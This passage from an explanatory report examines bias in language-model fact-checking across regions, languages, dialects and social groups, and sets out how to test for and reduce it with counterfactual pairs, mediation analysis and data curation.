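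GPT-4o therefore looks almost fair when judged by selective accuracy, but it gave verdicts on a much smaller share of claims about the South. The certainty rates of the larger models, including GPT-4o, fell by between 22.0% and 28.4%. The share of all claims that receive a correct verdict is the certainty rate multiplied by selective accuracy. If the falls in certainty rate and selective accuracy are both relative, as the paper's wording suggests, GPT-4o gave between 25% and 31% fewer correct verdicts on claims about the South, mostly because it gave fewer verdicts, which selective accuracy doesn't measure.

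Withholding a verdict is better than giving a wrong one, but it still leaves more true claims about the South unconfirmed and more false ones unflagged. The small models gave definite verdicts too readily. Llama-2 7B did so on up to 88% of claims and was right only about 60% of the time.

The early reasoning model o1-preview had the best balance, with its certainty rate falling by only 12.4% and its selective accuracy by 6.2%. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims at November 2024 prices, compared with less than 10 cents for the smallest models. Poorer fact-checking organisations could therefore end up with the tools most often confidently wrong. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may have a smaller gap or a better trade-off between cost and accuracy.

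The two sets of claims also differed in ways other than geography, so the Southern claims may simply have been harder. The models used only what they had learned in training, with no search or separate claim expansion. An expansion would draw on the same uneven knowledge, and the leakage test by Yoon and colleagues suggests that hypothetical documents are least useful where a model's knowledge is weakest.

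Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) ran a bigger test in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, with five models and 61,514 claims in 30 languages, and found large differences between languages. They give the most detail for GPT-3.5, which was wrong on 49.9% of claims in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 41.9% in Polish, but on only 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch.

Differences in topic, age and type of claim don't fully explain these gaps. In an analysis that controlled for several such features, the odds of a correct verdict were 0.43 times as high for Arabic as for English. At that ratio, if GPT-3.5 were right about 75% of the time on a set of English claims, it would be right about 56% of the time on similar Arabic ones. A shortage of training text doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because there is plenty of Arabic, Polish and Italian text online, and GPT-3.5 did significantly worse in all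 three languages than in English.

Another possibility is that fact-checkers in different countries choose different claims. A model that tends to answer "false" will look more accurate in a country where fact-checkers mostly publish debunkings than in one where they also confirm true statements. The error rates combine true claims wrongly flagged as false with false claims the model missed, so they don't show whether Serbian speakers would be harmed more by unfair labels or by unchecked rumours.

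Saju and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was wrong on 41.2% of claims stated as facts but only 21.3% of those expressed as opinions. They didn't test claim expansion, and the two types of claim may have differed in ways other than wording. But if the wording matters, normalising a post such as "I think they're keeping our kids out" into a plain statement of fact could make the claim harder for a model to judge.

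### Dialects of English

Speakers of the same language can also get unequal results. *DIA-HARM* converted texts from nine existing datasets into 50 English dialects, producing about 195,000 samples, and tested 16 detectors, programs that label a text real or fake. The detectors don't expand the text or look for evidence, so the results concern only how wording affects the labels.

The paper defines the robustness gap for a dialect d as

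Δ_d = Acc(f, X_SAE) − Acc(f, X_d)

where f is the detector, X_SAE is a set of texts in Standard American English, X_d is the same set in the dialect, and Acc is the share of texts that the detector labels correctly. A positive gap means that the detector does worse on the dialect. The published results use F1 instead of accuracy.

Most detectors trained only on standard English lost only 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 when human-written text was converted into dialect. On AI-written text they did slightly better in dialect than in standard English, perhaps because the conversion left the usual signs of AI writing intact. One detector, CT-BERT, improved by 11.4 points on human-written text, probably because it had been trained on tweets about COVID-19 and had done badly on the original news articles.

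Some failures are much larger than the averages, and the choice of detector can matter more than the dialect. An older detector called dEFEND missed 3.1% of the false texts in Standard American English but 26.7% of them in rural African American English. mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, missed 1.7% and 5.0%. Two other models, RoBERTa and XLM-R, missed 27 to 29 percentage points more false texts in dialect than in standard English when the data mixed human and AI writing.

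General-purpose language models did worse than most of the trained detectors. The F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 87.3 on standard English to an average of 67.2 on the dialects. Bakke and Heggelund tested HerO with the same model, although HerO also provides it with evidence.

These results for language models need some caution. Llama scored 74.1 on Indian English but only 41.9 on colloquial American English, which should be closer to the standard. Something other than dialect, such as a difference between the test samples, may have affected the scores. The paper also reports that another model, Mistral-7B, had an F1 of 78.3 but missed 99.3% of false texts. These figures contradict each other, because a model that missed so many couldn't score that high.

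#### False flags or missed flags

It is hard to tell which kind of error dialect speakers would face more often. Converting human-written text into dialect raised the rate of missed flags by an average of 1.4 percentage points and the rate of false flags by 0.6. Missed flags rose more than false flags in 33 of the 50 dialects. More missed flags would mainly hurt audiences, since false stories written in their dialect would be more likely to go unflagged.

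But the researchers also counted the texts that a detector judged correctly in standard English and wrongly in dialect. Among these texts, false flags outnumbered missed flags by 27,020 to 4,169, or about 6.5 to 1, which would mainly hurt people who write in dialect. The dialects with the most false flags included rural African American English, Bahamian English and a variety of Fijian English.

By count, dEFEND produced the most new false flags of any detector, but its false-flag rate is lower in nearly every dialect than in standard English. Counts and rates can differ because a test with many more true texts than false ones offers more chances for false flags, and because the count leaves out errors that the conversion corrected. These reasons don't seem enough to explain the discrepancy, which remains unresolved. The rates are easier to interpret because they account for the number of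 true and false texts.

Training can also change which type of error is the bigger problem. When the researchers trained the detectors on dialect text alone, RoBERTa's F1 on dialects rose from 87.3 to 97.1, but on average false flags became the bigger problem in 43 of the 50 dialects. A developer who looked only at F1 might think the training had fixed the detectors, even if some of the harm had moved from audiences to authors.

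The detectors usually gave their errors high confidence scores, whatever the direction of the error. Confidence was above 95% for 81.4% of the false flags in the count, so sending only the uncertain cases to a human would miss most of them. Twitter posts made up about a third of the test data but 71.7% of the false flags, probably because a few dialect features make up a larger part of a short text.

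#### Dialect made by rules

A tool called Multi-VALUE produced the study's dialect text from standard English, so none of it was written by people using dialect. The tool applied up to 189 grammatical rules, using each more often if the feature is common in the dialect. It turned "will join forces" into "finna join forces" and "the worst place" into "that most worst place". This keeps the topic and most of the vocabulary fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between posts by different people.

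The drawback is that the results may not sound like a real speaker. Someone who says "finna" would probably not use it in a formal news report. In Multi-VALUE's own evaluation, native speakers accepted more than 95% of its changes. But on *DIA-HARM*'s measure of whether a text's features suit its dialect, human-written samples averaged only 0.196, apparently out of 1.

The researchers regard their results as a lower bound, since real dialect also differs in vocabulary, style and structure. That is plausible, but the results could also overstate the effect. Detectors may have reacted to awkward text rather than to dialect, in which case they would do better on real speakers' writing than on the samples. Testing this would require true and false claims that people wrote in their own dialects, and the researchers know of no dataset of such disinformation.

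Claim expansion might help, because a system that accurately restated a dialect post in standard English before judging it could avoid the detectors' problem. But the restatement might change the meaning, as with the clinic that "be turning people away".

### When the system knows who is speaking

A stated identity can influence a model even when the text stays exactly the same. In Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, language models graded identical answers to maths and coding problems and identical school essays, with only the student's name, ethnicity or gender changed. The researchers measured how often the grade depended on the student:

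EI = (1/n) × (number of answers whose grade changed)

where n is the number of answers, and an answer counts as changed if any two versions received different grades.

The grade changed for 0% to 18% of answers, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o's rate reached 17%, while Claude 3 Sonnet's never exceeded 6.7%. The clearest preference was in essays, where models scored the same work higher when the student was supposedly Hispanic than when the student was supposedly Asian. Differences between men and women were smaller.

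Zhou and Di Eugenio also replaced the student's details with meaningless placeholders to see how often grades changed by chance. They report that real identities generally caused more changes than placeholders did. But the measure counts any disagreement among the versions, so it rises with the number of versions. The comparison is fair only if both tests used the same number of versions.

In a second experiment, the models received one correct and one incorrect answer and had to guess which student had written each. They tended to attribute fewer correct answers and more incorrect ones to Black students. However, the task forced the models to guess from irrelevant information. The grading test is closer to fact-checking, where a system would judge a claim rather than guess its author.

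Asking the models to explain their reasoning reduced their bias in guessing but had almost no effect on their bias in grading. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a verdict was fair.

These studies tested older models on grading schoolwork and did not involve claim expansion. Chalehchaleh and colleagues, who varied speakers' job titles in a real fact-checking task, found only small differences between genders. Still, the grading results suggest one way an expansion could do harm without any stereotype. If it described the author of the Eastfield post as "a Roma mother" when the post didn't mention this, that detail might affect the verdict.

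### Misinformation within a disability community

In Facebook groups about disability, the same people often write the posts, read them and are the subject of them. Members exchange advice on matters such as how to apply for a Medicaid waiver, a form of American public support. Prazak, Padovani and colleagues collected 1,407 checkable posts from 20 public groups for *Disability misinformation on Facebook* (March 2026). They compared their own verdicts with those of GPT-4o, o1 and Originality.ai, a commercial tool.

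The tools were generally good at recognising accurate posts but varied in how well they detected misinformation, so missed misinformation is a bigger concern here than accurate posts being wrongly flagged. If a tool fails to flag a post that gives the wrong deadline for a waiver, a family may lose support it was entitled to. Groups about developmental disabilities seemed especially vulnerable to misinformation, so the same rate of missed flags would leave their members with more false advice.

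The study doesn't show that the tools serve disabled people worse than others, because it has no comparison group. Accurate posts may be easier to recognise than inaccurate ones on any subject. The study also didn't test claim expansion. Rules for disability services vary from place to place, so an expansion that filled in the usual rule might make a wrong local deadline look right.

### What a wrong label does to readers

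A wrong verdict matters more if people believe it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. Another group also saw fact-checks by humans, another saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and another could choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

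ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, getting three right and four wrong and being unsure about 13. Reporting only its 90% accuracy on false headlines would have made it look like a good fact-checker.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

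The wrong labels had a clearer effect. Most readers didn't simply adopt the label, but when ChatGPT called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.75 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19 points). With a similar fall, the Eastfield mother would lose about one in eight of her believers if everyone had believed her to begin with, and a larger share if fewer people had.

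Uncertain answers also did harm. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9.12 points and willingness to share it rose by 9.77. Readers may have taken the answer as a sign that the story could be true. This makes the caution reported by Qazi and colleagues more worrying. If a model more often labels false claims from the Global South "unsure", a platform that publishes those answers might spread the claims further than if it had published nothing.

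ChatGPT's answers also made people 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that it had correctly confirmed. But it marked 13 of the 20 true headlines "unsure", so few headlines benefited.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's answers were more willing to share both true and false headlines than people who didn't. The answers may not have caused this difference, because someone already interested in a headline may be more likely both to look it up and to share it.

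The estimates for wrong and uncertain labels depend on only four true headlines and two false ones, so a different selection might have given quite different results. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, though people might trust the remaining ones more. DeVerna and colleagues didn't vary claim expansion or compare headlines about different social groups, and readers' responses could well depend on the group. Someone who already distrusts Roma families might readily accept a "false" label on the Eastfield post, while the families' neighbours might trust what they had seen instead.

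## How to test whether expansion disadvantages a group

To measure how much claim expansion contributes to the gaps between groups, a researcher would have to change only the group in a claim and track how the expansion, the evidence and then the verdict change. Researchers have already tried most parts of such a test on job applications, hospital patients and characters in novels.

### Building the pairs

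The test starts with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a claim that differ only in the social group they name or signal. One version might be "Eastfield primary school turned away three Roma families this autumn", and the other could be the same sentence about three white British families. The second sounds slightly odd, because people seldom mention that someone belongs to the majority. Surnames typical of each group would read more naturally, but names also suggest social class. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own test of hiring, lending and medical decisions.

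If a language model writes the pairs, it might add a stereotype while changing the group, and this fault in the test materials would then be mistaken for bias in the fact-checking system. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a hiring audit that used model-written variants, suggests having people review a sample. Simple find-and-replace can also produce faulty pairs. For example, replacing "Black" with "white" in a claim about Black Friday would produce nonsense. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) warns that identity words can have several meanings and that a text may refer to the same group more than once.

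The researcher then runs each version through the whole system several times, say ten, because the model may write a different expansion each time. Every run should start in a new session so that the model never receives both versions together. The researcher saves the expansion, the retrieved documents, the verdict and, if the system provides it, the probability of each label. The most common of the ten verdicts can serve as that version's verdict.

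### Flips and gaps

Suppose that all the claims are true. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the system flags only the minority version, and c the number in which it flags only the majority version. Then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The flip rate measures how often changing the group changes the verdict, whichever group benefits. To find out who does worse, the researcher compares error rates:

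false-flag gap = (false flags / true claims) for the minority − (false flags / true claims) for the majority

missed-flag gap = (missed flags / false claims) for the minority − (missed flags / false claims) for the majority

The fractions are the standard false positive and false negative rates, and *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) defines them the same way. A positive gap means the minority group does worse. With pairs of true claims, the false-flag gap is (b − c) / n. Measuring the missed-flag gap requires a separate set of false claims.

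The table shows invented results for 400 pairs of true claims.

| | Majority version flagged | Majority version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Minority version not flagged | 14 | 306 |

The verdict differs in 44 pairs, so the flip rate is 11%. The system wrongly flags 80 minority versions (20%) and 64 majority versions (16%), a false-flag gap of four percentage points. The flip rate alone doesn't show how often the minority is worse off, because the majority version does worse in 14 of the 44 flips.

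McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between 30 and 14 could easily be chance. It ignores the 356 pairs with matching verdicts and calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 ≈ 5.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If flips were equally likely in both directions, an imbalance at least this large would occur in about 1.6% of tests. The statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 7.2 points. It also doesn't identify the cause, because the group's name in the claim itself could have affected the verdict.

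Four hundred pairs is a fairly small test. If the true gap were four points and the flip rate 11%, it would detect the gap only about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 points, the rough estimate based on the largest shift that Bakke and Heggelund measured, a test would need about 13,500 pairs. These figures hold only if the pairs are independent; four hundred variations on a dozen sentences would provide much less information.

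### Separating the expansion from the claim

To isolate the effect of the expansion, the researcher can pair each version of the claim with each version's expansion, which gives four combinations, or cells. The flag rates below are invented. They match the 400-pair example in the two cells where a claim is paired with its own expansion.

| | Expansion written for the majority version | Expansion written for the minority version |
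|---|---|---|
| Majority claim | 16% | 18% |
| Minority claim | 17% | 20% |

Let Y(a, m) be the flag rate for claim version a with the expansion written for version m. The four-point gap then divides into two parts:

direct effect = Y(minority, majority) − Y(majority, majority) = 17% − 16% = 1 point

effect through the expansion = Y(minority, minority) − Y(minority, majority) = 20% − 17% = 3 points

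This method is called causal mediation analysis. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) explains the direct effect with a court's test for sex discrimination in hiring, which is whether the employer would have made a different decision if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. In a fact-checking system, the expansion is one of the things held fixed. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the method for language models, where researchers often use it to study a model's internal activity.

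The share of the gap attributed to the expansion depends on which claim the researcher holds fixed. With the majority claim, changing the expansion raises the flag rate from 16% to 18%, so the expansion appears to account for two points instead of three. The results differ because the minority claim and its own expansion together raise the flag rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher should therefore publish all four rates.

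Since the model can write many expansions for one claim, the result shouldn't depend on a single unrepresentative one. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of credit decisions, describes a version of the method that draws the intermediate step at random from all those that could have occurred for one group. For claims, this means averaging each cell over all ten expansions.

An expansion written about white British families makes little sense next to a claim about Roma families, so the researcher would have to change the group's name in the expansion and leave the rest alone. For example, if the sentence "Roma parents leave places unclaimed" appeared only in the Roma expansion, it would become "white British parents leave places unclaimed" when paired with the claim about white British families. This change may weaken the idea, because the verdict model may rate it as less likely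 to be true of another group. The test could then underestimate the expansion's effect.

The four cells also can't show whether the system would be fairer without expansion. To find out, the researcher needs to run the system without it. If the gap were six points without expansion and four with it, expansion would be reducing the minority's disadvantage overall, even though differences between the expansions accounted for most of the remaining gap.

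If a system uses the expansion only to search, the researcher can also rerun the verdict step on the minority claim with the documents saved for the majority version, again with the group's name changed. If the verdict stays the same, the difference in evidence probably didn't matter for that claim.

### Subtracting ordinary variation

A verdict can flip for reasons unrelated to the group, such as a model's reaction to one surname rather than another. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, measured this variation in a task where models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. They took passages from fiction and made four versions of each. Two had the original genders, with the names in different places, and two had the genders reversed. They then calculated

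ΔI = I_across − I_within

where I_across is how often a model was right on one version and wrong on another of a different gender, and I_within is how often this happened between versions of the same gender.

For the language model BERT-base, I_across was 20.8% and I_within was 16.0%. Most of the apparent gender effect therefore also occurred when only the names changed. The remaining 4.8-point difference was statistically significant, as were the smaller differences for the other three models.

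Averages hid some of the bias, as in Park and colleagues' study. BERT-large was only half a point more accurate on male versions than on female ones, not a significant difference, but its ΔI was 2.3 points. Errors against men in some passages had partly cancelled errors against women in others.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of hospital triage, Young and Matthews (2026) show how much ordinary variation can matter. They used real emergency records with invented first names and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5. They changed the gender and name in 9,346 records and kept the symptoms, age and medicines the same. In another version, they removed the name, age and gender, which should have left the two members of each pair identical. The table's last column, calculated from their published ratios, is the percentage of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating minus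 the percentage in which the man did.

| Model | Flip rate, gender and name changed | Flip rate, name, age and gender removed | Net gap against women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would show sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded it. But three of the models flipped about as often, or more often, when the texts should have been identical, so their high flip rates are poor evidence of gender bias. Removing a patient's age may make the case harder to rate, so the second column could overstate the noise in the first. The researchers ran Gemini twice on the same 500 records and found almost no flips, but judging by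 the table, this result doesn't seem to apply to the other models.

The evidence of bias in DeepSeek is still convincing because its ratings mostly changed in one direction. It gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and this ratio fell to 1.00 when the details were removed. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, flipped 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, but almost equally in both directions. Subtracting these from the 12.0% that flipped between the man and the woman leaves only 2.1 points, less than the net gap of 4.4 points. The net gap can be larger because a slight preference can tip many borderline cases the same way without greatly increasing the number of flips.

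For Gemini, changing only the name flipped 18.5% of ratings, more than changing both name and gender did. That is hard to explain as an effect of names. Young and Matthews ran the name test through a different hosting service from the main test, and that difference may have caused many of the flips. All versions of a claim should go through the same service, preferably in random order.

A test of fact-checking could copy the four-version design, using two Roma surnames and two majority surnames for each claim. If swapping one Roma surname for the other flipped 9% of verdicts, only two percentage points of the 11% flip rate in the 400-pair example would be linked to the group. The net gap of four points would remain, as long as it didn't depend on one unusual name.

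### When the swap changes the truth

The main objection to counterfactual pairs is that changing the group can change whether a claim is true. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* calls such cases "asymmetric counterfactuals" and gives the example of "black power" and "white power", where the second phrase is more likely to be toxic. The objection is even stronger for fact-checking. If Eastfield turned away three Roma families but no white British ones, a system is right to support the claim about Roma families and refute the same claim about white British families.

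One remedy is for fact-checkers to recheck whether each version is true, and for the researcher to count flips only in pairs where the answer is the same. Xie and colleagues similarly discarded a set of four passages unless the annotators gave the same answer for every version. After this and other filters, they kept 1,002 of 2,585 sets. Rechecking is slow, and it could leave few pairs about real events.

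Excluding implausible swaps takes less work. After leaving out thousands of pregnancy-related visits, Young and Matthews excluded 22 of their 9,368 records from the comparison because those records involved conditions such as prostate or ovarian complaints. Exclusion works when most cases make sense for either group, but in fact-checking it might remove the most important claims, because a report of discrimination against Roma families often has no plausible majority version.

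Another option is to compare real claims about different groups, matched by truth, topic, date and amount of published evidence. This keeps the facts intact, but good matches are hard to find. Xie and colleagues found that differences between unmatched texts changed both the size and the direction of the apparent bias in a model called SpanBERT-large. The model was 5.3 points more accurate for men on an existing set of Wikipedia passages, but 3.2 points more accurate for women on their own original passages from fiction. When they used all four versions of each passage, it was 1.9 points more accurate for men.

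A researcher could avoid the problem by inventing the evidence as well as the claim. Each version of the Eastfield story would then be true according to its own small collection of documents, and the admissions record and news report in the two collections would differ only in the group they name. Xie and colleagues used fiction partly because changing a character's gender seldom contradicts history. But less has been published about many minorities, and a test with equal evidence leaves out that disadvantage.

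A test can change a claim's stated author instead of its subject without affecting whether the claim is true. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a striking example in which DeepSeek Reasoner scored its agreement with a text at 0.85 when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China". Rewriting a claim in dialect, as *DIA-HARM* did, also doesn't affect its truth if the meaning stays the same. But both methods test for bias against a claim's author rather than against the people the claim is about.

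The best test for bias against the subjects of claims probably uses invented evidence to isolate the effect of the expansion, and matched real claims to see whether the effect also occurs in practice. Rechecked pairs would be better than either, but there may not be enough of them.

### Testing the test

A test can also miss a real bias or show one that doesn't exist. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job, loan and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. To check how small a bias they could detect, they planted artificial biases in some rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. A fact-checking test could do the same by adding a known stereotype to some of the expansions.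 If the test missed the stereotype's effect, a finding of "no bias" would be weak evidence that the other expansions were unbiased.

Researchers in one study nearly reported a bias that didn't exist. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. If a researcher drops one version of an application because a run failed or the pair is implausible, the other version has to be dropped too.

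The answers a test allows can also affect its result. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had models compare job applicants in pairs, and most models called nearly every pair a tie when they could. When the researchers forced a choice, the models mostly chose whichever applicant appeared first, and one comparison suggested severe discrimination that disappeared once ties were allowed. Similarly, a fact-checking test without a "not enough evidence" option could make uncertainty look like bias.

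Allowing a model to answer "unknown" can hide a bias. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested models that return a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. One commercial model correctly answered "unknown" to 99.5% of ambiguous questions, but the probabilities of its other answers still leaned towards stereotypes. Across the models, changing the order of the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices. A fact-checking test should therefore vary the order of the labels and save the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

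### When a good score hides a slant

Even a system with a respectable accuracy score can consistently misrepresent a community. Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, had trained annotators label 1,698 texts about homelessness from Reddit, X, news sites and council meetings in American cities. Six models then labelled the same texts. For each label, the researchers calculated a prevalence gap, which is the share of texts that the models gave the label minus the share that the annotators did. This equals

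(wrongly added labels − wrongly omitted labels) / all texts

On average, the models identified opposition to local shelters or services in 14% of the texts, compared with 2.5% for the annotators, which is more than five times as often. They often mistook a mention of housing, or a question, for opposition. They also missed many factual claims, identifying them 30.5 percentage points less often than the annotators on average. Five of the six models didn't detect a claim in "Those people are not throw away people just because they are homeless."

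This bias was hard to predict from the F1 scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 43.5 out of 100 when given examples, and a small Qwen model averaged 32.3. But Qwen exaggerated opposition to shelters by 27.4 points, about seven times as much as GPT-4.1's 4.0. A city that used Qwen to monitor opinion might abandon a shelter because of opposition that barely existed.

The study didn't compare homeless people with another group or test claim expansion, so it can't show that the models treated homeless people worse than others. But it suggests an inexpensive addition to the 400-pair test. Human fact-checkers could judge a random sample of real claims about each group, and the researcher could compare the share the system flagged with the share that deserved a flag. This comparison can't replace the two error gaps, because wrong flags and missed flags cancel out in it.

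The result also depends on how the researcher combines repeated answers. When Karr and colleagues counted a text as opposing shelters if any of the six models labeled it that way, the combined labels overstated opposition by 21.0 points. Requiring at least half of the models to agree reduced the overstatement to 5.7 points, and requiring all six to agree led to an understatement of 2.6 points. A researcher who runs each claim ten times also needs a rule for combining the answers and should choose it before looking at the results.

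## Reducing the bias by changing the data

Data curation is one way to close a gap that a test has found between groups. It means choosing, balancing, filtering or adding to the data that a system learns from or searches. A fact-checking system that expands claims uses several datasets, each of which affects a different step. The table applies these datasets to the Eastfield claim about three Roma families.

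| Data | Possible change | What it could improve | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expanding model's pretraining text | Keep more text by and about Roma people | The model's knowledge, and so its expansions | The company that builds the model |
| The expanding model's fine-tuning examples | Add expansions that don't guess why the families got no places | The expansions | Anyone able to retrain the model |
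| The classifiers' labelled claims | Add the same claim about other groups | The choice of claims to check, and the verdict | The system's developer |
| The collection searched for evidence | Add the Roma newspaper's report | The evidence | The system's developer |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses a vast amount of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that uses examples of a particular task. Improving one set of data can't fully make up for a fault in another. For example, even a perfectly neutral expansion can't help a system find a newspaper report that isn't in the collection.

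### Filtering the pretraining text

Deleting offensive text before training may keep models from learning stereotypes from it. Developers have often done this with a blocklist, which removes every web page that contains a banned word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed, including some about same-sex marriage.

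*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar drawback in methods of making language models less toxic. The models became worse at continuing text that was in African American English or mentioned minorities. The paper attributes this to accidental patterns in toxicity datasets, which can lead a system to treat a dialect or a group's name as a sign of abuse. A model with this fault might write a poor expansion of a post such as "they be turning people away at that clinic", though nobody seems to have tested that.

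Newer filters use trained classifiers as well as word lists, but many still favour mainstream English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts classed as African American and White mainstream English. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove the African American English texts.

The size of this bias is uncertain because the tool that sorted the texts by dialect makes many mistakes. When native speakers read C4 texts that the tool had rated at least 90% likely to be African American English, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the texts it picked out were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. The 42% figure from 2021 is also uncertain because it relied on the same tool.

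Filtering also did some good, since the native speakers judged fewer of the texts to be stereotyped or inappropriate in the filtered version of C4 than in the unfiltered one. They still thought that 24.5% of the filtered texts they rated reinforced stereotypes. Some of the text came from companies imitating the dialect in adverts. Switching the filters off would therefore bring back both real speech and caricatures of it.

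Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how filters affect text about people rather than text by them. They identified the people named in samples of web pages, looked up their gender and origin, and counted how many mentions of them each of seven filters removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans. The table shows three of the filters.

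| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The first two filters removed more mentions of women than of men, but they didn't consistently remove more mentions of post-colonial people. The Wikipedia filter, which is meant to select well-written text, removed far more overall but left about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful. Word lists can also be crude, and one of the most frequent matches in a list of hateful terms was "married to".

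In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The blocklist of sexual words had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they don't measure how much of all the text about each group the filters remove.

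A developer who uses someone else's model usually can't tell what its filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that model builders had become less open about filtering. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, described only briefly and in general terms how the company removed harmful text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that builders publish each word list along with how often it flags text about different groups. Builders can also label toxic text instead of deleting it and use the labels later in training. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that the makers of Llama 3 did this.

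### Adding more text about minorities

The case for more diverse pretraining text is strongest where a model lacks knowledge. A model whose training text rarely includes the word *nikah* is unlikely to use it in a hypothetical document about weddings.

But more text about a minority doesn't guarantee that the model will mention it more often. Models can amplify a majority beyond its share of the data, which is what Seth and colleagues suspected when GPT-4 Turbo wrote so few stories about Indian Muslims. A rough formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that a share p of the training text about weddings describes a minority's weddings, and that k measures how strongly the system favours likely text when it writes. The minority's share of the output is then about

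pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With k = 1, the output matches the training text. With k = 2, a minority that makes up 14% of the training text makes up only 2.6% of the output, and doubling its share of the training text to 28% raises its share of the output to 13%. If the model always chose the likeliest option, the minority would not appear in the output unless it made up more than half of the training text. Real models choose one word or part of a word at a time, so the formula is only an illustration, but it suggests that developers should check the model's output as well as its training text.

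There is little direct evidence that language models amplify the bias in their training data. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 used words for men in 83% of its responses to prompts about occupations. That would be amplification only if such words appeared in a smaller share of similar passages in its training text. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) mentions research in which "distilled" models, small ones trained to imitate larger ones, had stronger biases than the originals. If this is still true, it matters for fact-checkers, who often choose small models to save money. The same paper mentions a translation study in which more training data made the output more fluent but possibly more biased.

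### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples with only the social group changed. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) traces the method to work from 2019 that dealt only with gender. The method trains a model on the same kind of pairs that are used to test for bias.

Suppose that a developer is training a classifier to score check-worthiness, and the data includes the Eastfield claim with the label "worth checking".

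1. The developer finds every word that signals the group. Here it is only "Roma", but a longer post might include surnames or a mention of a Roma festival.
2. A program replaces these words to make new versions, such as "Eastfield primary school turned away three Polish families this autumn."
3. A person removes versions that are ungrammatical or make no sense.
4. Someone who knows the subject checks whether the original label still holds for each version.
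5. The developer adds the approved versions to the training data with that label, and keeps all versions of a claim out of the test data.

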